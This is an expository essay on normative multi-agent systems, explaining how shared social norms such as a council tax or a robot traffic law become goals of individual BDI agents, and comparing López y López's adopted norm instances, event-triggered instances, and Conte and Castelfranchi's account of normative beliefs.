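# How shared social norms become goals of individual agents

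## Norms, agents and goals: the background

A norm is a society's or group's rule about what certain agents, called its addressees, must or must not do in given circumstances. Philosophers and social scientists have long studied norms. Computer scientists took them up in the early 1990s, when they began to build multi-agent systems, in which many programs or robots share an environment and each makes its own decisions. They hoped norms would do for artificial agents some of what they do for people, such as letting strangers predict one another's behavior without anyone in charge.

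A norm is shared by a group but has to be carried out by individuals. Suppose a town has a council tax that every adult except full-time students must pay in November or be fined £100. Even if the town posts the rule to every house, it will receive no money until individual residents form the goal of paying and act on it. Theories of norms disagree about how a rule like this becomes a resident's goal.

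Most norms have the same parts as the tax rule: addressees (adults), circumstances (November), an exception (full-time students), a required outcome (payment) and a sanction. Hollander and Wu (2011), in *The Current State of Normative Agent-Based Systems*, use "sanction" for rewards as well as punishments, so a discount for early payers would count as one, like the fine. They also treat a rule as a norm only if most of a population considers it valid, and the threshold for "most" depends on the application. A lawyer would say the tax binds residents because the council passed it, whatever they think of it.

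The second example comes from *Group Norms for Multi-Agent Organisations* (Aldewereld, Dignum and Vasconcelos, 2014). The children of a class must clean their classroom together, and if they don't, the whole class misses morning break. The tax rule requires something of each person, so Amina has done her part once she has paid, whatever her neighbour does. The classroom rule requires one result from all the children, so Amina can sweep for an hour and still lose her break with the rest if the room is dirty. A resident can achieve the goal of paying her own tax by herself, but no child can achieve the goal of the class cleaning the room together by herself. The classroom rule is a group norm, and with group norms the agents who are addressed, those who do the work and those who are blamed may be different.

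### How a BDI agent decides

Many of the artificial agents in this literature follow the BDI design, named for beliefs, desires and intentions. The idea goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of human planning. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, tried to connect the formal theory of such agents with working implementations. When Hollander and Wu surveyed norm-following agents in 2011, most of the implementations they found were still based on the BDI design.

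Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true about its surroundings, itself and other agents. They can be incomplete or false. Desires, or goals, are the states of the world that the agent would like to bring about. An intention is a goal that the agent has settled on and chosen a plan for.

*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) describes a decision loop that could, for example, run a program that manages a household's bills. The program first senses new information, in this case by reading the morning's post and finding a tax bill. It then revises its beliefs so that they don't contradict what it has learned. If it believed that the householder was still a full-time student, and therefore exempt, and the bill shows otherwise, it drops that belief. Next it uses its beliefs and existing intentions to generate options. It could pay the bill, query it, or hold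 the money back for a boiler repair it has booked. It deliberates, decides to pay, and plans to move money out of savings today and pay on Friday. Paying the bill is now an intention. The program carries out the first step of the plan, and the loop starts again with any new information.

The loop has no step for norms. If the program pays the tax, it may do so only because it has the goal of avoiding fines, in which case the tax rule has influenced it only as another fact about the world. A designer who wants the rule to influence the program as a norm has to add it somewhere, such as in the beliefs, the step that generates options, or the step that weighs them. Alternatively, the designer can leave the loop unchanged and remove some of the plans it chooses from.

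### Norms as built-in constraints

In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) proposed coordinating agents through social laws instead of plans. They imagined about a hundred mobile robots in a Stanford building, programmed by various members of the department. One programmer could not realistically control them all, but if everyone programmed freely and the robots had to negotiate each time two were about to collide, they might spend much of their time negotiating. Instead, the designers agree in advance on a social law that every robot keeps to the right of the path. Each programmer obeys the law and can assume that the others do, which prevents head-on collisions without a traffic controller or communication between robots.

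Shoham and Tennenholtz proved what such laws can achieve on a grid of *n* by *n* squares. If the robots cannot sense one another at all, a law can send them all along a single winding route through every square. No two robots collide and each can reach any destination, but the trip can take on the order of *n*² steps. On a grid of 100 by 100, a robot may have to cross nearly ten thousand squares to reach the one just behind it. If the robots can detect others one square away, a law can do much better by laying a coarser grid of one-way lanes over the original, with first come, first served at the junctions. The robots are then free to plan routes close to the best possible. But Shoham and Tennenholtz also showed that finding a useful law for an arbitrary system is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly as the system grows.

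In this building, though, the programmers hold the norm, not the robots. A robot can keep right without any belief about keeping right or any goal of doing so, because it simply has no plan for driving on the left. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore guarantee that there will be no collisions only "provided that all programmers abide by the law". Tennenholtz (1998) later pointed out that when every agent has a different designer, some designers may find a given law irrational to follow. For example, a robot that never waits its turn at a junction delivers its parcels sooner, as long as the others keep waiting.

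### Why designers wanted norms that agents can break

Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013), in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, use train tickets to contrast hard constraints with norms that agents can break. A railway can install gates that open only for a valid ticket, which is a hard constraint, or nearly one, since a determined passenger can break the gate. Or it can let anyone board and send inspectors through the carriages, so that passengers can break the rule but risk a penalty. Gates suit prohibitions but are not much use for obligations, because a gate cannot make people do something, such as pay council tax. The town could deduct the tax from wages, but then residents would have no action left for a norm to guide.

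Researchers are therefore interested in agents that can represent a norm, work out whether it applies to them, and decide whether to comply. Such agents are also useful because norms change over time. López y López, Luck and d'Inverno argue in *A Normative Framework for Agent-Based Systems* that designers cannot list all the norms in advance, since agents with their own interests keep running into new conflicts, which may call for new norms. As an example of change in human norms, Mellema, Jensen and Dignum (2020) recall in *Social rules for agent systems* that Dutch society once expected women to stay at home with the children, whereas now both men and women often work part-time. If the rule of the road changes, somebody has to reprogram a robot that has "keep right" built into its plans, but an agent that stores the rule as a separate item can drop it and adopt another.

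Moving between societies creates the same need, even when one society is a sub-group of the other. Hollander and Wu point out that a sub-group may reject a norm that the wider population accepts, and may have norms that the wider population lacks.

An agent's instructions and norms can also conflict. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot guide dog whose user tells it to go forward because the pedestrian light is green. The dog detects a car running the red light and moves the other way. If it could only obey, it would have led its user into the road. For conflicts between two written norms, lawyers have old tie-breakers, which Andrighetto and colleagues list: a specific exception overrides a general rule, a higher authority overrides a lower one, and a later rule overrides an earlier one. An agent can use these only if it stores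 both norms, with some record of who issued each and when. A robot that merely lacks certain plans can't use them, because it has no stored norms to compare.

Slavkovik and colleagues also think disobedience can be useful, because agents who break a norm openly and give reasons show whoever maintains it that it may need reform. They worry especially about digital platforms, where it is easy to turn every norm into a constraint and so prevent anyone from protesting by breaking it. They support their case with worked examples and conceptual analysis, but no implemented system. They accept that constraints are enough for artefacts without agency, which seems right. For a warehouse whose owner programs every robot, a fixed traffic law still looks like the better choice because it rules out collisions, whereas norms that robots can break need monitoring and sanctions, and robots will still occasionally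 crash.

Mellema and colleagues claim that social rules motivate as well as constrain, which is the most important point for explaining how norms become goals. Their example is a cyclist who means to respect the traffic rules and therefore plans to leave home early for a meeting. But a constraint alone could produce the same plan. If every plan that involves jumping a red light is deleted, any decent planner that wants to be on time will also leave early. Council tax is a better example. Deleting plans gets a resident to pay only if all the remaining plans include paying, which is roughly the effect the winding route had on the robots. If an agent has more freedom than that and no fine to fear, the obligation has to give it a new goal.

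### Three meanings of "internalisation"

The usual word for taking a norm on board is "internalisation". Unfortunately it covers at least three different things.

Sometimes an agent only represents the norm. A traveller has read that diners in the country she is visiting leave a tip. She knows the rule and can predict that the waiter will be annoyed if she leaves nothing, but she may still think the custom is silly and does not concern her.

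It can also mean adopting the norm, that is, accepting it as a rule to reason with. For López y López and colleagues, an agent that adopts a norm makes its own copy of it, from which it can derive new goals. An agent can still disobey a norm it has adopted. Suppose a man joins a library and accepts its rule of silence, but later takes a call from the hospital at his desk. He has broken a rule that he holds himself to, unlike the traveller if she walks out without tipping.

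The most demanding sense is following the norm for its own sake. Mellema and colleagues imagine people who keep to the right of the street in the middle of the night, when no one else is there. These people can't be doing it to avoid collisions or disapproval, but they could be doing it out of habit. Mellema and colleagues also describe habits as behaviour that has gradually become detached from the goal it once served, so someone who keeps right out of habit isn't doing it for the sake of the norm or anything else.

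Hollander and Wu come close to this demanding sense when they write that external sanctions and similar measures enforce a norm until an agent internalises it, after which internal mechanisms do most of the enforcing. Whether their description fully meets that sense depends on the mechanism. If a person pays her tax to escape guilt, she is arguably still avoiding a penalty, though one she imposes on herself.

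The difference is easy to miss from outside. Suppose three residents of a town pay the same local tax. The first knows the rule but thinks the council had no right to make it, and pays because of the fine. The second accepts the rule but would skip a year if his boiler broke. The third would pay even if the council abolished the fine. As long as the boiler works and the fine remains, all three make identical payments, so the town can't tell them apart from its accounts.

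## The norm as a copy that each agent adopts

The three residents pay the same council tax, so the difference between them must lie in how each came to pay it. López y López and colleagues attribute this difference to the copy that an agent makes of a norm it adopts. A resident has such a copy if they accept the tax, but not if they merely know about it. The doctoral thesis *Social Power and Norms* (Lopez y Lopez, 2003) gives the fullest version of the proposal.

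The framework is written in Z, a software specification language based on set theory and logic, so readers can check what the definitions imply. In a few places, the implications don't quite match the surrounding prose.

### The seven parts of a norm

The council tax is Lopez y Lopez's own example, and the thesis fills in all seven parts of it:

| Part of the norm | Council tax |
|---|---|
| Normative goals | The tax is paid |
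| Addressees | Everyone over 18 |
| Beneficiaries | The council |
| Context | Every November |
| Exceptions | Being a full-time student |
| Rewards | None |
| Punishments | A fine of up to £100 |

The framework calls the outcomes that a norm requires its "normative goals". Since goals are states of the world, the tax norm requires only that the tax be paid, and the resident can choose to pay by bank transfer or in cash at the counter. López y López and colleagues prefer this to a list of required actions because it suits agents that are driven by goals and can find their own way to comply. Prohibitions can also be expressed as goals, as in a curfew that requires children not to be outside the house after nine.

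Rewards and punishments are also goals, but for other agents. The resident has to arrange the payment, and an official has to enforce the fine.

Full-time students over 18 are addressees like everyone else, but the exception means that nobody can punish them for not paying while they are students. A student can therefore adopt the norm in her first year and owe nothing until she graduates. The exception then stops applying, and she has to pay under the norm she has already adopted.

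Only three of the seven parts are compulsory. A norm must demand something of somebody in some circumstances, but beneficiaries, exceptions, rewards and punishments are optional. Lopez y Lopez uses the optional parts to classify norms. An obligation always has a punishment, and a social commitment, such as a deal between friends, always has a reward. A social code has neither. The thesis's example of a social code is letting elderly passengers have the seats on a bus, which people do out of sympathy, to show that they conform, or as an end in itself.

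### One copy for each addressee

In this framework, the norm itself is an abstract specification that exists in the society. All the agents know it, but none of them works with it directly. When an agent adopts the norm, it creates a copy that serves as a mental attitude, like a belief or an intention, and it can infer new goals from that copy. López y López and colleagues call the copy a "norm instance" and, citing Conte and Castelfranchi, describe this process as internalisation, in the sense of adoption. Other researchers use "norm instance" for something quite different, so it is safer to call the agent's copy an adopted instance.

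An item *i* is an instance of a norm *n* if *i* has exactly one addressee, that addressee is also an addressee of *n*, and the other six parts of *i* are identical to those of *n*. If 40,000 adults adopt the council tax norm, there are 40,000 instances, which differ only in their addressee. One reason to define instances is to be able to say that a single resident has fulfilled the norm, whatever the others have done.

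The definition requires an agent's copy to match the public norm exactly, which is strict for something that is supposedly in the agent's head. If Ben, who lives in the town, misremembers the month as December or the fine as £50, what he has stored is not an instance of the norm. The definition therefore doesn't allow a BDI agent to have a faulty copy of a norm, even though such an agent can have false beliefs.

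The formal account of adoption also contains a small error. The operation that adds a norm to the agent's store adds the public norm with all its addressees, not the copy with one addressee that the prose describes. The mismatch doesn't show in the notation because norms and instances have the same type. An easy fix would be to replace the list of addressees with the agent's own name before storing the norm. The check on whether the agent has already adopted the norm would then have to look for a copy of it. Nothing else in the framework seems to depend on the error.

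### How an agent comes to adopt a norm

López y López, Luck and d'Inverno, in *Normative Agent Reasoning in Dynamic Societies*, give four conditions for adoption:

- The agent recognises itself as an addressee.
- It has not already adopted the norm.
- A recognised authority issued the norm.
- The agent has a reason to stay in the society.

A sixteen-year-old doesn't adopt the council tax norm, because it isn't addressed to him. Ben also doesn't adopt a "tax" that his neighbour made up, because the neighbour has no authority to impose one.

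Adoption is the agent's own decision because it depends on the agent having a reason to stay. Without that condition, the agent would simply take on whatever the authorities issued. To see whether it has a reason, the agent compares the importance of the goals that membership helps with the importance of the goals that its duties would hinder. For example, Ben has a reason to stay in the town if living there lets him keep a job that matters to him at 9 on some scale and, at worst, his duties would make him miss a holiday that matters at 4.

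If the comparison favors leaving, ties to other members can still keep an agent from doing so. The agent may have decided to comply with a norm but not yet done so. It may owe something to a member who once helped it without being offered a reward or threatened with punishment. It may belong to a group whose members help one another, and one of them may need help now. Or another member may be able to block a goal that matters more to the agent than everything its duties hinder.

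An agent that stays only because of a threat still counts as adopting norms "autonomously", because it has consulted its own goals. This is a thin notion of autonomy, but it seems to be intended. Lopez y Lopez requires only that whoever issues the norm has power over the agent, and this power need not be official. Members of a gang of armed robbers may accept orders from their leader even though the gang does not share the loot equally.

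The agent weighs the value of membership, not the merits of the tax. Ben can think the tax unfair and still adopt it, along with every other norm that applies to him, because he wants to live in the town. Earlier researchers proposed that agents should reject norms that an authority issues for its own benefit. López y López and colleagues think this is too restrictive as a general rule. A businessman writes most of his company's rules to make a profit, and employees adopt them as long as they want to keep working there.

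### From the copy to a goal

Adoption doesn't settle whether the agent will comply. Ben's copy sits idle until November, and then he has to deliberate.

He first picks out the active norms, which are the adopted norms whose context he believes holds. So if he wrongly thinks he is still a full-time student, he will conclude that he is exempt and set the norm aside.

Next the agent checks each active norm against his current goals. A norm is conflicting if bringing about its required outcome would hinder one of those goals, and non-conflicting otherwise. A robot lawnmower that must keep away from lakes has a conflicting norm if it can avoid hitting a child only by veering towards the water. Hindering a goal means getting in the way of some step towards it, even if the agent could still reach the goal by another route. The thesis's definition of conflict between goals is much too broad, however.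 Lopez y Lopez says that one goal conflicts with another whenever the other does not logically follow from it, so buying bread would conflict with mowing the lawn. She presumably means that the two goals can't both hold, as with being inside and outside a room at once.

Finally, he divides the same active norms again, into intended norms, which he will comply with, and rejected norms, which he won't. How he divides them depends on his strategy, and Lopez y Lopez describes quite a few. A "social" agent complies with every norm it has adopted, and a "rebellious" agent with none. A "fearful" agent complies whenever a norm has a punishment, even if the punishment would not affect any of its goals. Some agents copy what they see other addressees do. Others comply with a norm only if its beneficiaries have kept norms that benefited the agent.

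Once the agent has decided, it updates its goals:

goals′ = (goals ∪ ngs) \ (hngs ∪ brs ∪ hps)

Here *goals* is the set of goals the agent has before the update and *goals′* is the set it has afterwards. The symbol ∪ combines two sets, and the backslash removes from the set on its left everything that is also in the set on its right. The other terms are:

- *ngs*, the required outcomes ("normative goals") of all the intended norms
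- *hngs*, the agent's current goals that those outcomes would hinder
- *brs*, its current goals that would benefit from the rewards for complying
- *hps*, its current goals that the punishments for the rejected norms would hinder

The required outcome of an intended norm becomes one of the agent's own goals, and the agent drops whatever this new goal makes impractical. It also drops the goals that its punishments will spoil, which represents the agent accepting the consequences of breaking a norm.

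An agent can drop the goals in *brs*, the ones that rewards help to achieve, because someone else is now expected to take care of them. In one of Lopez y Lopez's examples, Mike agrees to pay for cinema tickets on Saturday and Ron agrees to pay for dinner in return. Once Mike has decided to keep his side of the deal, he can stop working on how to get dinner. For simplicity, the model assumes that rewards always arrive and punishments always follow. But in the example, Ron doesn't have to pay if he has no money. Mike would then go without dinner, because he has dropped the goal of getting it.

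The update compares the required outcomes with the agent's existing goals but not with one another, so it can miss a clash between two norms. Suppose Ben decides in a single round to comply with a work rule that requires him to be at the depot at nine on Friday and a family rule that requires him to be at home then. The formula would add both outcomes to his goal set. A separate condition in the framework forbids goals that clash with intended norms, so Ben cannot make this update, but neither the formula nor the condition determines which norm he should give up.

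### A resident under pressure

López y López and colleagues describe in detail one strategy they call "pressured". A pressured agent complies with a norm only if the punishment would hinder one of its goals. If complying would also hinder some of its goals, the agent complies only if the goals threatened by the punishment are more important.

The comparison needs a measure of importance. In the thesis, each goal is linked to one or more motivations, each with an intensity. A goal's importance is the intensity of its strongest motivation, and a set of goals is as important as its most important goal.

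Suppose that in November Ben has the goals of going away for a weekend and having his boiler repaired in January. If he pays the tax now, he can't afford the weekend. If he doesn't pay it, the fine will arrive in January, when he needs the money for the plumber. The weekend has an importance of 4 and the boiler repair 7.

The norm is conflicting, because paying hinders the weekend. The fine hinders a goal of importance 7 and paying hinders one of importance 4, so Ben decides to pay. His goals change as follows:

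goals′ = ({weekend, boiler} ∪ {tax paid}) \ {weekend} = {boiler, tax paid}

The fine would have hindered the boiler repair, but the repair stays in the set because Ben has rejected no norms. At the update, *hps* covers only the punishments for norms that the agent has rejected.

Now reverse the numbers. The weekend is his sister's wedding and has an importance of 7, while the boiler is merely noisy and has an importance of 4. Paying would cost him more than the fine would, so he rejects the norm:

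goals′ = {weekend, boiler} \ {boiler} = {weekend}

He goes to the wedding and has no goal concerning the tax. Because the model assumes that punishment is certain, he gives up on the boiler straight away in November, even if the council never notices that he hasn't paid. If the two importances had been equal, he would also have refused under the formal rule.

Suppose instead that Ben is so rich that the fine would not hinder any of his goals. He then rejects the norm, and his goals remain {weekend, boiler}. He rejects it even if the tax would not hinder them either. On this account, complying makes no sense for a pressured agent when the punishment threatens none of its goals. It can therefore adopt a norm, find that it could follow the norm without hindering its goals, and break it anyway. It will also break every social code it has adopted, because social codes have no punishments.

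Rewards have the same weakness. Lopez y Lopez imagines a mother who promises her son a spinach pie if he cleans his room. The promise has no effect if he doesn't like spinach.

The outcome also depends on how one measures the importance of a set of goals. Suppose that paying the tax would hinder three goals, each of importance 4, and the fine would hinder one of importance 7. If Ben considers only the most important goal on each side, he compares 4 with 7 and pays the tax. If he adds up the importance of the goals on each side, he compares 12 with 7 and refuses. Lopez y Lopez mentions addition as an alternative and says the thesis needs only some way to compare sets of goals. That is reasonable for a specification, but anyone who built such an agent would have to choose a measure.

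### Obligations that arise event by event

Adopted instances don't help the council much. A resident who has never accepted the tax has no copy of it, but the council still wants to say that he owes this year's tax and to fine him if he doesn't pay.

Even for residents like Ben, the same copy is used every November. Lopez y Lopez describes a cycle in which an instance becomes active, the agent fulfils or violates it, a reward or punishment may follow, and the instance waits to become active again. The cycle repeats until the authorities abolish the norm. But the rule for updating the record adds instances to the lists of fulfilled and violated ones and never removes them. If Ben pays one year and not the next, the same instance ends up on both lists, and the record doesn't show which year he missed. The seven parts also don't include a deadline. If the council updates its record twice in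 early November, a resident who means to pay on the 30th is already on the list of violators.

Researchers who want to monitor norms therefore often use "norm instance" in a different sense, to mean a particular obligation or prohibition that arises when a norm's conditions come true for a particular agent. This can be called a triggered instance. Suppose a conference requires its reviewers to return a review of each paper they receive before the organisers notify the authors. Each paper a reviewer receives gives her a new obligation with its own deadline. If she receives five papers, she can meet three of these obligations and violate the other two.

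de Brito, Hübner and Boissier (2019), in *Coupling the normative regulation with the constitutive state management*, use a model of this sort that comes from Panagiotidi and colleagues. A norm in this model is a list of six items: the agent who must comply, and conditions for activation, maintenance, deactivation, repair and timeout. In their example, an agent who is driving must not cross a red light until she stops driving, and if she does cross one she must pay a fine before time 500. Driving is the activation condition, not crossing a red light is the maintenance condition, no longer driving is the deactivation condition, paying the fine is the repair condition, and time 500 is the timeout.

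When somebody starts to drive, a monitoring program creates an active instance of the norm with her name filled in. If she finishes the journey without crossing a red light, she has fulfilled her obligation and the instance becomes deactivated. If she crosses one, the instance becomes violated. She can repair the violation by paying in time, which also deactivates the instance. Otherwise the instance becomes failed, and she can no longer repair the violation. To create the instance, the monitor checks only that the activation condition holds and the deactivation condition does not. It does not check whether the driver accepts the norm or has even heard of it.

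*Custard* (Chopra and Singh, 2016) goes further in representing norm instances outside the agents. It distinguishes a norm schema, such as a hospital's prohibition on disclosing information about a patient, from its instances, each of which names a particular patient. Custard is a language for writing schemas, and a compiler turns each schema into database queries that find its instances and the stage each has reached.

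One of their examples is a company that stores patients' health records. When a patient signs up, this creates a commitment by the company to give any third party she approves access to her records within a day of her approval. When she approves someone, such as a health coach, the commitment becomes "detached", meaning that the company now has to act. The company discharges the commitment if it sends the coach credentials in time and violates it otherwise. If the patient could no longer approve anyone, the commitment would expire.

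All of this follows from records of who did what and when. The philosopher John Searle holds that social facts of this kind depend on mental representation, but Chopra and Singh say his claims about mental representation don't apply to their setting. They also treat the stages as events, so a violation stays on the record permanently, whereas the driver's instance leaves the violated state once she pays her fine.

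A record of separate events can also support norms about how often someone breaks another norm. In the same example, the company promises to declare a third party "out of compliance" if it forwards a patient's data to others more than twice in a year. The company could not keep that promise if it had only one copy of the prohibition for each third party, marked to show that the third party had violated it.

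Even careful researchers can mix the two meanings of "norm instance". De Brito and colleagues cite López y López and Luck for the term and describe instances as copies of norms that agents follow. Yet their own instances appear as soon as the activation condition holds. A reader who followed the citation might mistakenly think that the driver had adopted a norm.

The number of adopted instances and the number of triggered instances can vary independently. The reviewer has one adopted instance and five triggered ones. In June, Ben has one adopted instance of the council tax and no triggered one. The resident who never accepted the tax has no adopted instance, but he gets a triggered one every November. *Programming norm-aware agents* describes a similar arrangement in software. An organisation creates obligations and prohibitions for individual agents while the system is running, and the agents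 decide only whether to comply or take the sanction.

The adopted instance can also differ from the triggered one, because it depends on the agent's beliefs, while the triggered one depends on the facts, or at least on the records. If Ben wrongly thinks he is exempt, he owes the tax but has no goal of paying it.

To meet its obligations, an agent needs to connect them to its goals, and the framework of López y López and colleagues doesn't quite do this. Suppose the reviewer's adopted instance of the norm requires her to return her review. When she receives five papers, she should acquire five goals, but the update stores required outcomes in a set, so adding the same outcome five times gives her only one goal. Her copy would need a blank for the paper's name, which she could fill in for each assignment, much as the monitoring program fills in the driver's name.

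### What the private copy adds

Ben believes that the town has a council tax, that he must pay it in November, and that he may have to pay a fine if he doesn't. It isn't obvious why he needs a copy of the norm as well. By definition, the copy adds nothing to the public norm except that it narrows the addressees to him, and he could work that out for himself.

The framework's best answer comes from Lopez y Lopez's account of plans. A plan in an agent's library is a recipe. When the agent selects a plan to achieve a goal, it makes a copy, called a "plan instance", which then directs what the agent does. A woman may know how to make paella for years without making it. On the evening she decides to cook one, she thinks of the same steps, but now she acts on them and goes out to buy rice. In the same way, Ben may know the tax rules of a dozen towns, but only the norms he has adopted can become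 active, reach his deliberation and add to his goals by this route.

A sceptic could reply that Ben doesn't need a copy, because he could put a tick next to his belief about the norm to show that he has adopted it. This seems right as a point about programming, and accepting it would not weaken the account much. The tick would serve the same purpose as the copy, since it would record Ben's adoption of the norm, which no belief about the town's rules contains.

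The comparison with plans is a little loose. An agent copies a plan after choosing to carry it out, so the copy is already part of an intention. But it copies a norm before deciding whether to comply, and it may then reject the norm every time it applies. A plan in use therefore corresponds to an intended norm, while an adopted norm is more like a plan that the agent has agreed to consider.

In *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, by Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, the agent's version of a norm contains more than the public one. Each relevant norm becomes a goal with up to three plans: violate the norm, conform to it, or carry on because it doesn't apply. In the paper's example, a commuter must have a valid ticket on public transport or pay a fine. The plan for conforming includes the extra step of buying a ticket. The designer links the norm to the commuter's plan for getting to work at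 a point where the commuter can buy a ticket, which may be at home if tickets are available online and at the station if they are not.

The designer also attaches notes to the plans on what matters to the commuter. Buying a ticket involves its price and a sense of contributing to the public good, while travelling without one involves the likely cost of a fine and some loss of reputation. The rule that passengers must have a ticket contains none of this information. The commuter can use the notes to decide whether to buy a ticket, knowingly travel without one, or take the car instead. Winikoff and colleagues compare their method with seven earlier approaches and find that none of the seven could add steps to a plan to comply with a norm.

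But in their method the designer translates the norms, so the agent doesn't decide whether to adopt them. The method also has trouble with some prohibitions. To obey a rule against being on a train without a ticket, an agent has to foresee that a course of action will put it in that position, and BDI platforms don't provide this foresight. The designer can usually avoid this problem by forbidding the agent to board without a ticket.

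Whether Ben's copy of the norm affects what he does depends on his strategy. Suppose his neighbour thinks the council had no right to set the tax and has adopted nothing. The neighbour treats the fine as a fact about the world, like a leak in the roof, and pays if the fine would hurt him more than the tax. If Ben is a pressured agent with the same goals, he pays in exactly the same cases, so his copy adds a step to his reasoning without changing his decision. If he is a social agent, he pays even when the fine wouldn't hurt him, because the tax is among the norms he has adopted, and without the copy he wouldn't pay.

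## The norm as a belief that gives rise to a goal

Ben and his neighbour may pay the council tax in exactly the same cases, although only Ben has adopted the norm of paying it. The cognitive scientists Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi would look for the difference in what each man's goal of paying depends on. In their theory, an agent that takes up a norm needs certain beliefs about the norm and a goal that rests on those beliefs, but not a copy of the norm itself.

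Conte and Castelfranchi (2006), in *The Mental Path of Norms*, treat a norm as one object with a social side and a mental side. The social side of the council tax includes the bills, the queue at the town hall in November and neighbours' remarks about people who don't pay. The mental side is what residents believe and want as a result. Castelfranchi (2015), in *A Cognitive Framing for Norm Change*, describes a loop between the two. The things residents see and hear change what they believe and want, a process he calls "immergence". Their actions then form a pattern that other people can see, which he calls "emergence".

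Castelfranchi (2013), in *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing*, criticizes many theories for treating norms only as a way to remove some of an agent's options or change their payoffs. Such theories assume that every goal starts as one of the agent's own desires. Castelfranchi regards duties, such as paying council tax, as goals that come from outside the agent, and he thinks people make norms largely to produce such goals. The council can't put the goal of paying into Ben directly, as a programmer could with a robot. Ben has to adopt it himself, and he will do so only if he has certain beliefs and some reason to adopt it.

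### Goals that depend on beliefs

Conte and Castelfranchi use the idea of a relativised goal, which comes from the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque. An agent holds a relativised goal because of a belief, and only as long as it holds that belief. *Norm internalization in artificial societies* (Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte, 2010) gives the example of someone who wants to sunbathe at the beach tomorrow because she expects sunshine. Once she stops expecting it, she no longer wants to go.

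Castelfranchi defines the adoption of another agent's goal in this way:

Goal-adopt(x, y, p) = R-Goal(x, p, Bel(x, Goal(y, p)))

R-Goal(x, p, b) means that agent x has the goal p because of the belief b and only while x holds b. Bel(x, q) means that x believes q, and Goal(y, p) means that y has the goal p. So x adopts y's goal p if x has that goal because x believes that y has it.

Castelfranchi himself points out that the formula also fits imitation. If Ben wants a dog because his neighbour wants one, he isn't doing anything for his neighbour. Castelfranchi therefore prefers a version in which x's goal is that y should *obtain* p, which includes y knowing that it has p. Under this version, if Ben pays his tax by pushing an unmarked envelope of cash through the town hall's letterbox, he hasn't quite adopted the council's goal, because the council won't know that he has paid.

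A normative goal is a goal relativised to a normative belief. Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte distinguish three such beliefs:

- The main belief is that there is a norm that requires, forbids or permits something.
- The belief of pertinence is that the agent belongs to the set of agents the norm applies to.
- The enforcement belief is that obeying the norm brings a reward, or breaking it a punishment.

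On this account, complying with a norm requires both the main belief and the belief of pertinence. Ben has a normative goal of paying if he wants to pay because he believes that a norm requires the town's adults to pay (the main belief) and that he is one of them (the belief of pertinence). He would stop wanting to pay if he lost either belief. A sanction supports a norm but isn't part of what makes it a norm.

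A resident may know about the tax but send the money because she loves the town library. Her goal is then an ordinary one, and she would keep sending the money if the tax were repealed. A normative goal can also become an ordinary one. Andrighetto and colleagues imagine a smoker who quits to follow a norm and notices after a few days that food tastes better, which gives the smoker a reason to abstain that could outlast the norm.

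The definition explains why a resident who accepts the tax as such would keep paying if the council abolished the fine. His goal depends only on his beliefs that the tax exists and applies to him, whereas the goal of a man who fears the fine also depends on his belief that the tax is enforced. Andrighetto and colleagues say that only the first man has internalised the norm. If the council abolished the tax itself, both men would stop paying, since no one could be fined for not paying it. An observer could therefore tell the two men apart if the council abolished the fine alone, but not if it abolished the tax.

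Andrighetto and colleagues would still call the goal of the man who fears the fine a normative goal, because they count the expectation of a sanction among the normative beliefs. This is a broad use of the term, since he would reason the same way about a protection racket.

### From a demand to an intention

Castelfranchi describes several steps between a norm and an action. Suppose Ben receives the demand as a bill. He has to recognise that it expresses a norm and isn't just a request or an abuse of power, which requires him to acknowledge the council's authority. An official who asks for the money must be asking in the council's name, and uniforms and headed paper help to show this. The council wants every adult in the town to pay, so Ben also has to recognise that he is one of them and notice that it is November.

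If he accepts the demand, he forms the normative goal of paying. He then considers his motives for obeying or disobeying, including the risk of punishment, how he would feel about a violation and how much he cares about respecting the norm. If he decides to obey, he forms an intention and acts on it. He can drop out at any of these steps:

| Step | How Ben might drop out | What kind of non-compliance results |
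|---|---|---|
| Believing that the norm exists | He takes the bill for a scam | He breaks the norm without knowing that it exists |
| Believing that it applies to him | He thinks he is still a full-time student | He knows the norm and breaks it by mistake |
| Adopting its demand as a goal | He sees no reason to do what the council wants | He knowingly disregards the norm |
| Deciding to comply | Another goal, or another norm he accepts, matters more | He knowingly breaks a norm he accepts |
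| Carrying out the intention | He has no money, or the bank loses the payment | He breaks the norm against his will |

The council sees the same unpaid bill in every case, but Castelfranchi doesn't think Ben is equally to blame in all of them. Blame requires that he could have acted differently and could have understood what he was doing. It doesn't require an intentional violation. If Ben threw the bill away unread, he broke the norm without knowing it, but he is still to blame because he could have known.

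In the framework of López y López and colleagues, Ben gets a goal only after he has decided to pay. For Conte and Castelfranchi, he has the goal before he decides, and it is one of the things he weighs.

### Reasons for taking over the demand

Believing that a norm applies to him doesn't give Ben a reason to adopt what it requires as a goal. The simplest reason to do so is to avoid a sanction, whether a fine or his neighbours' disapproval.

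An agent may also adopt the demand because it serves another of his goals. Castelfranchi compares this to Adam Smith's butcher, who provides his customers' dinner because he wants their money. A builder might pay his tax promptly because he hopes for a contract from the council. Someone with this kind of reason has no objection to cheating if he can still get the benefit.

Cheating makes less sense when two agents share a goal and need each other to achieve it, a case Castelfranchi treats separately as cooperation. If two children want a heavy cupboard moved and neither can lift it alone, a child who only pretends to lift defeats her own purpose. This reasoning doesn't apply as well to norms with many addressees. In a class of thirty, a child who wants the room clean can stop sweeping and probably still get a clean room.

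Finally, Ben may accept the norm as such. He then has a standing goal of respecting the council's authority and its rules, which in November means paying the tax. Castelfranchi calls this kind of adoption "adhesion". The council wants residents to pay the tax, and it also wants them to adopt its demand because the council made it. A resident who adheres to the norm adopts both goals.

### The case against reducing norms to incentives

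Castelfranchi argues that norms ideally work by being accepted as norms. He gives the example of an old man on a bus who thinks he has a right to another passenger's seat. If she gets up because the bus has reached her stop, because he threatens her, or because he offers her two dollars, he gets the seat, but she hasn't acknowledged his right. If she gets up out of pity, he owes her gratitude. But if she gets up because she agrees that he has a right to the seat, he owes her nothing, and she would have wronged him by staying seated. So the man has a practical interest in her motive as well as in the seat.

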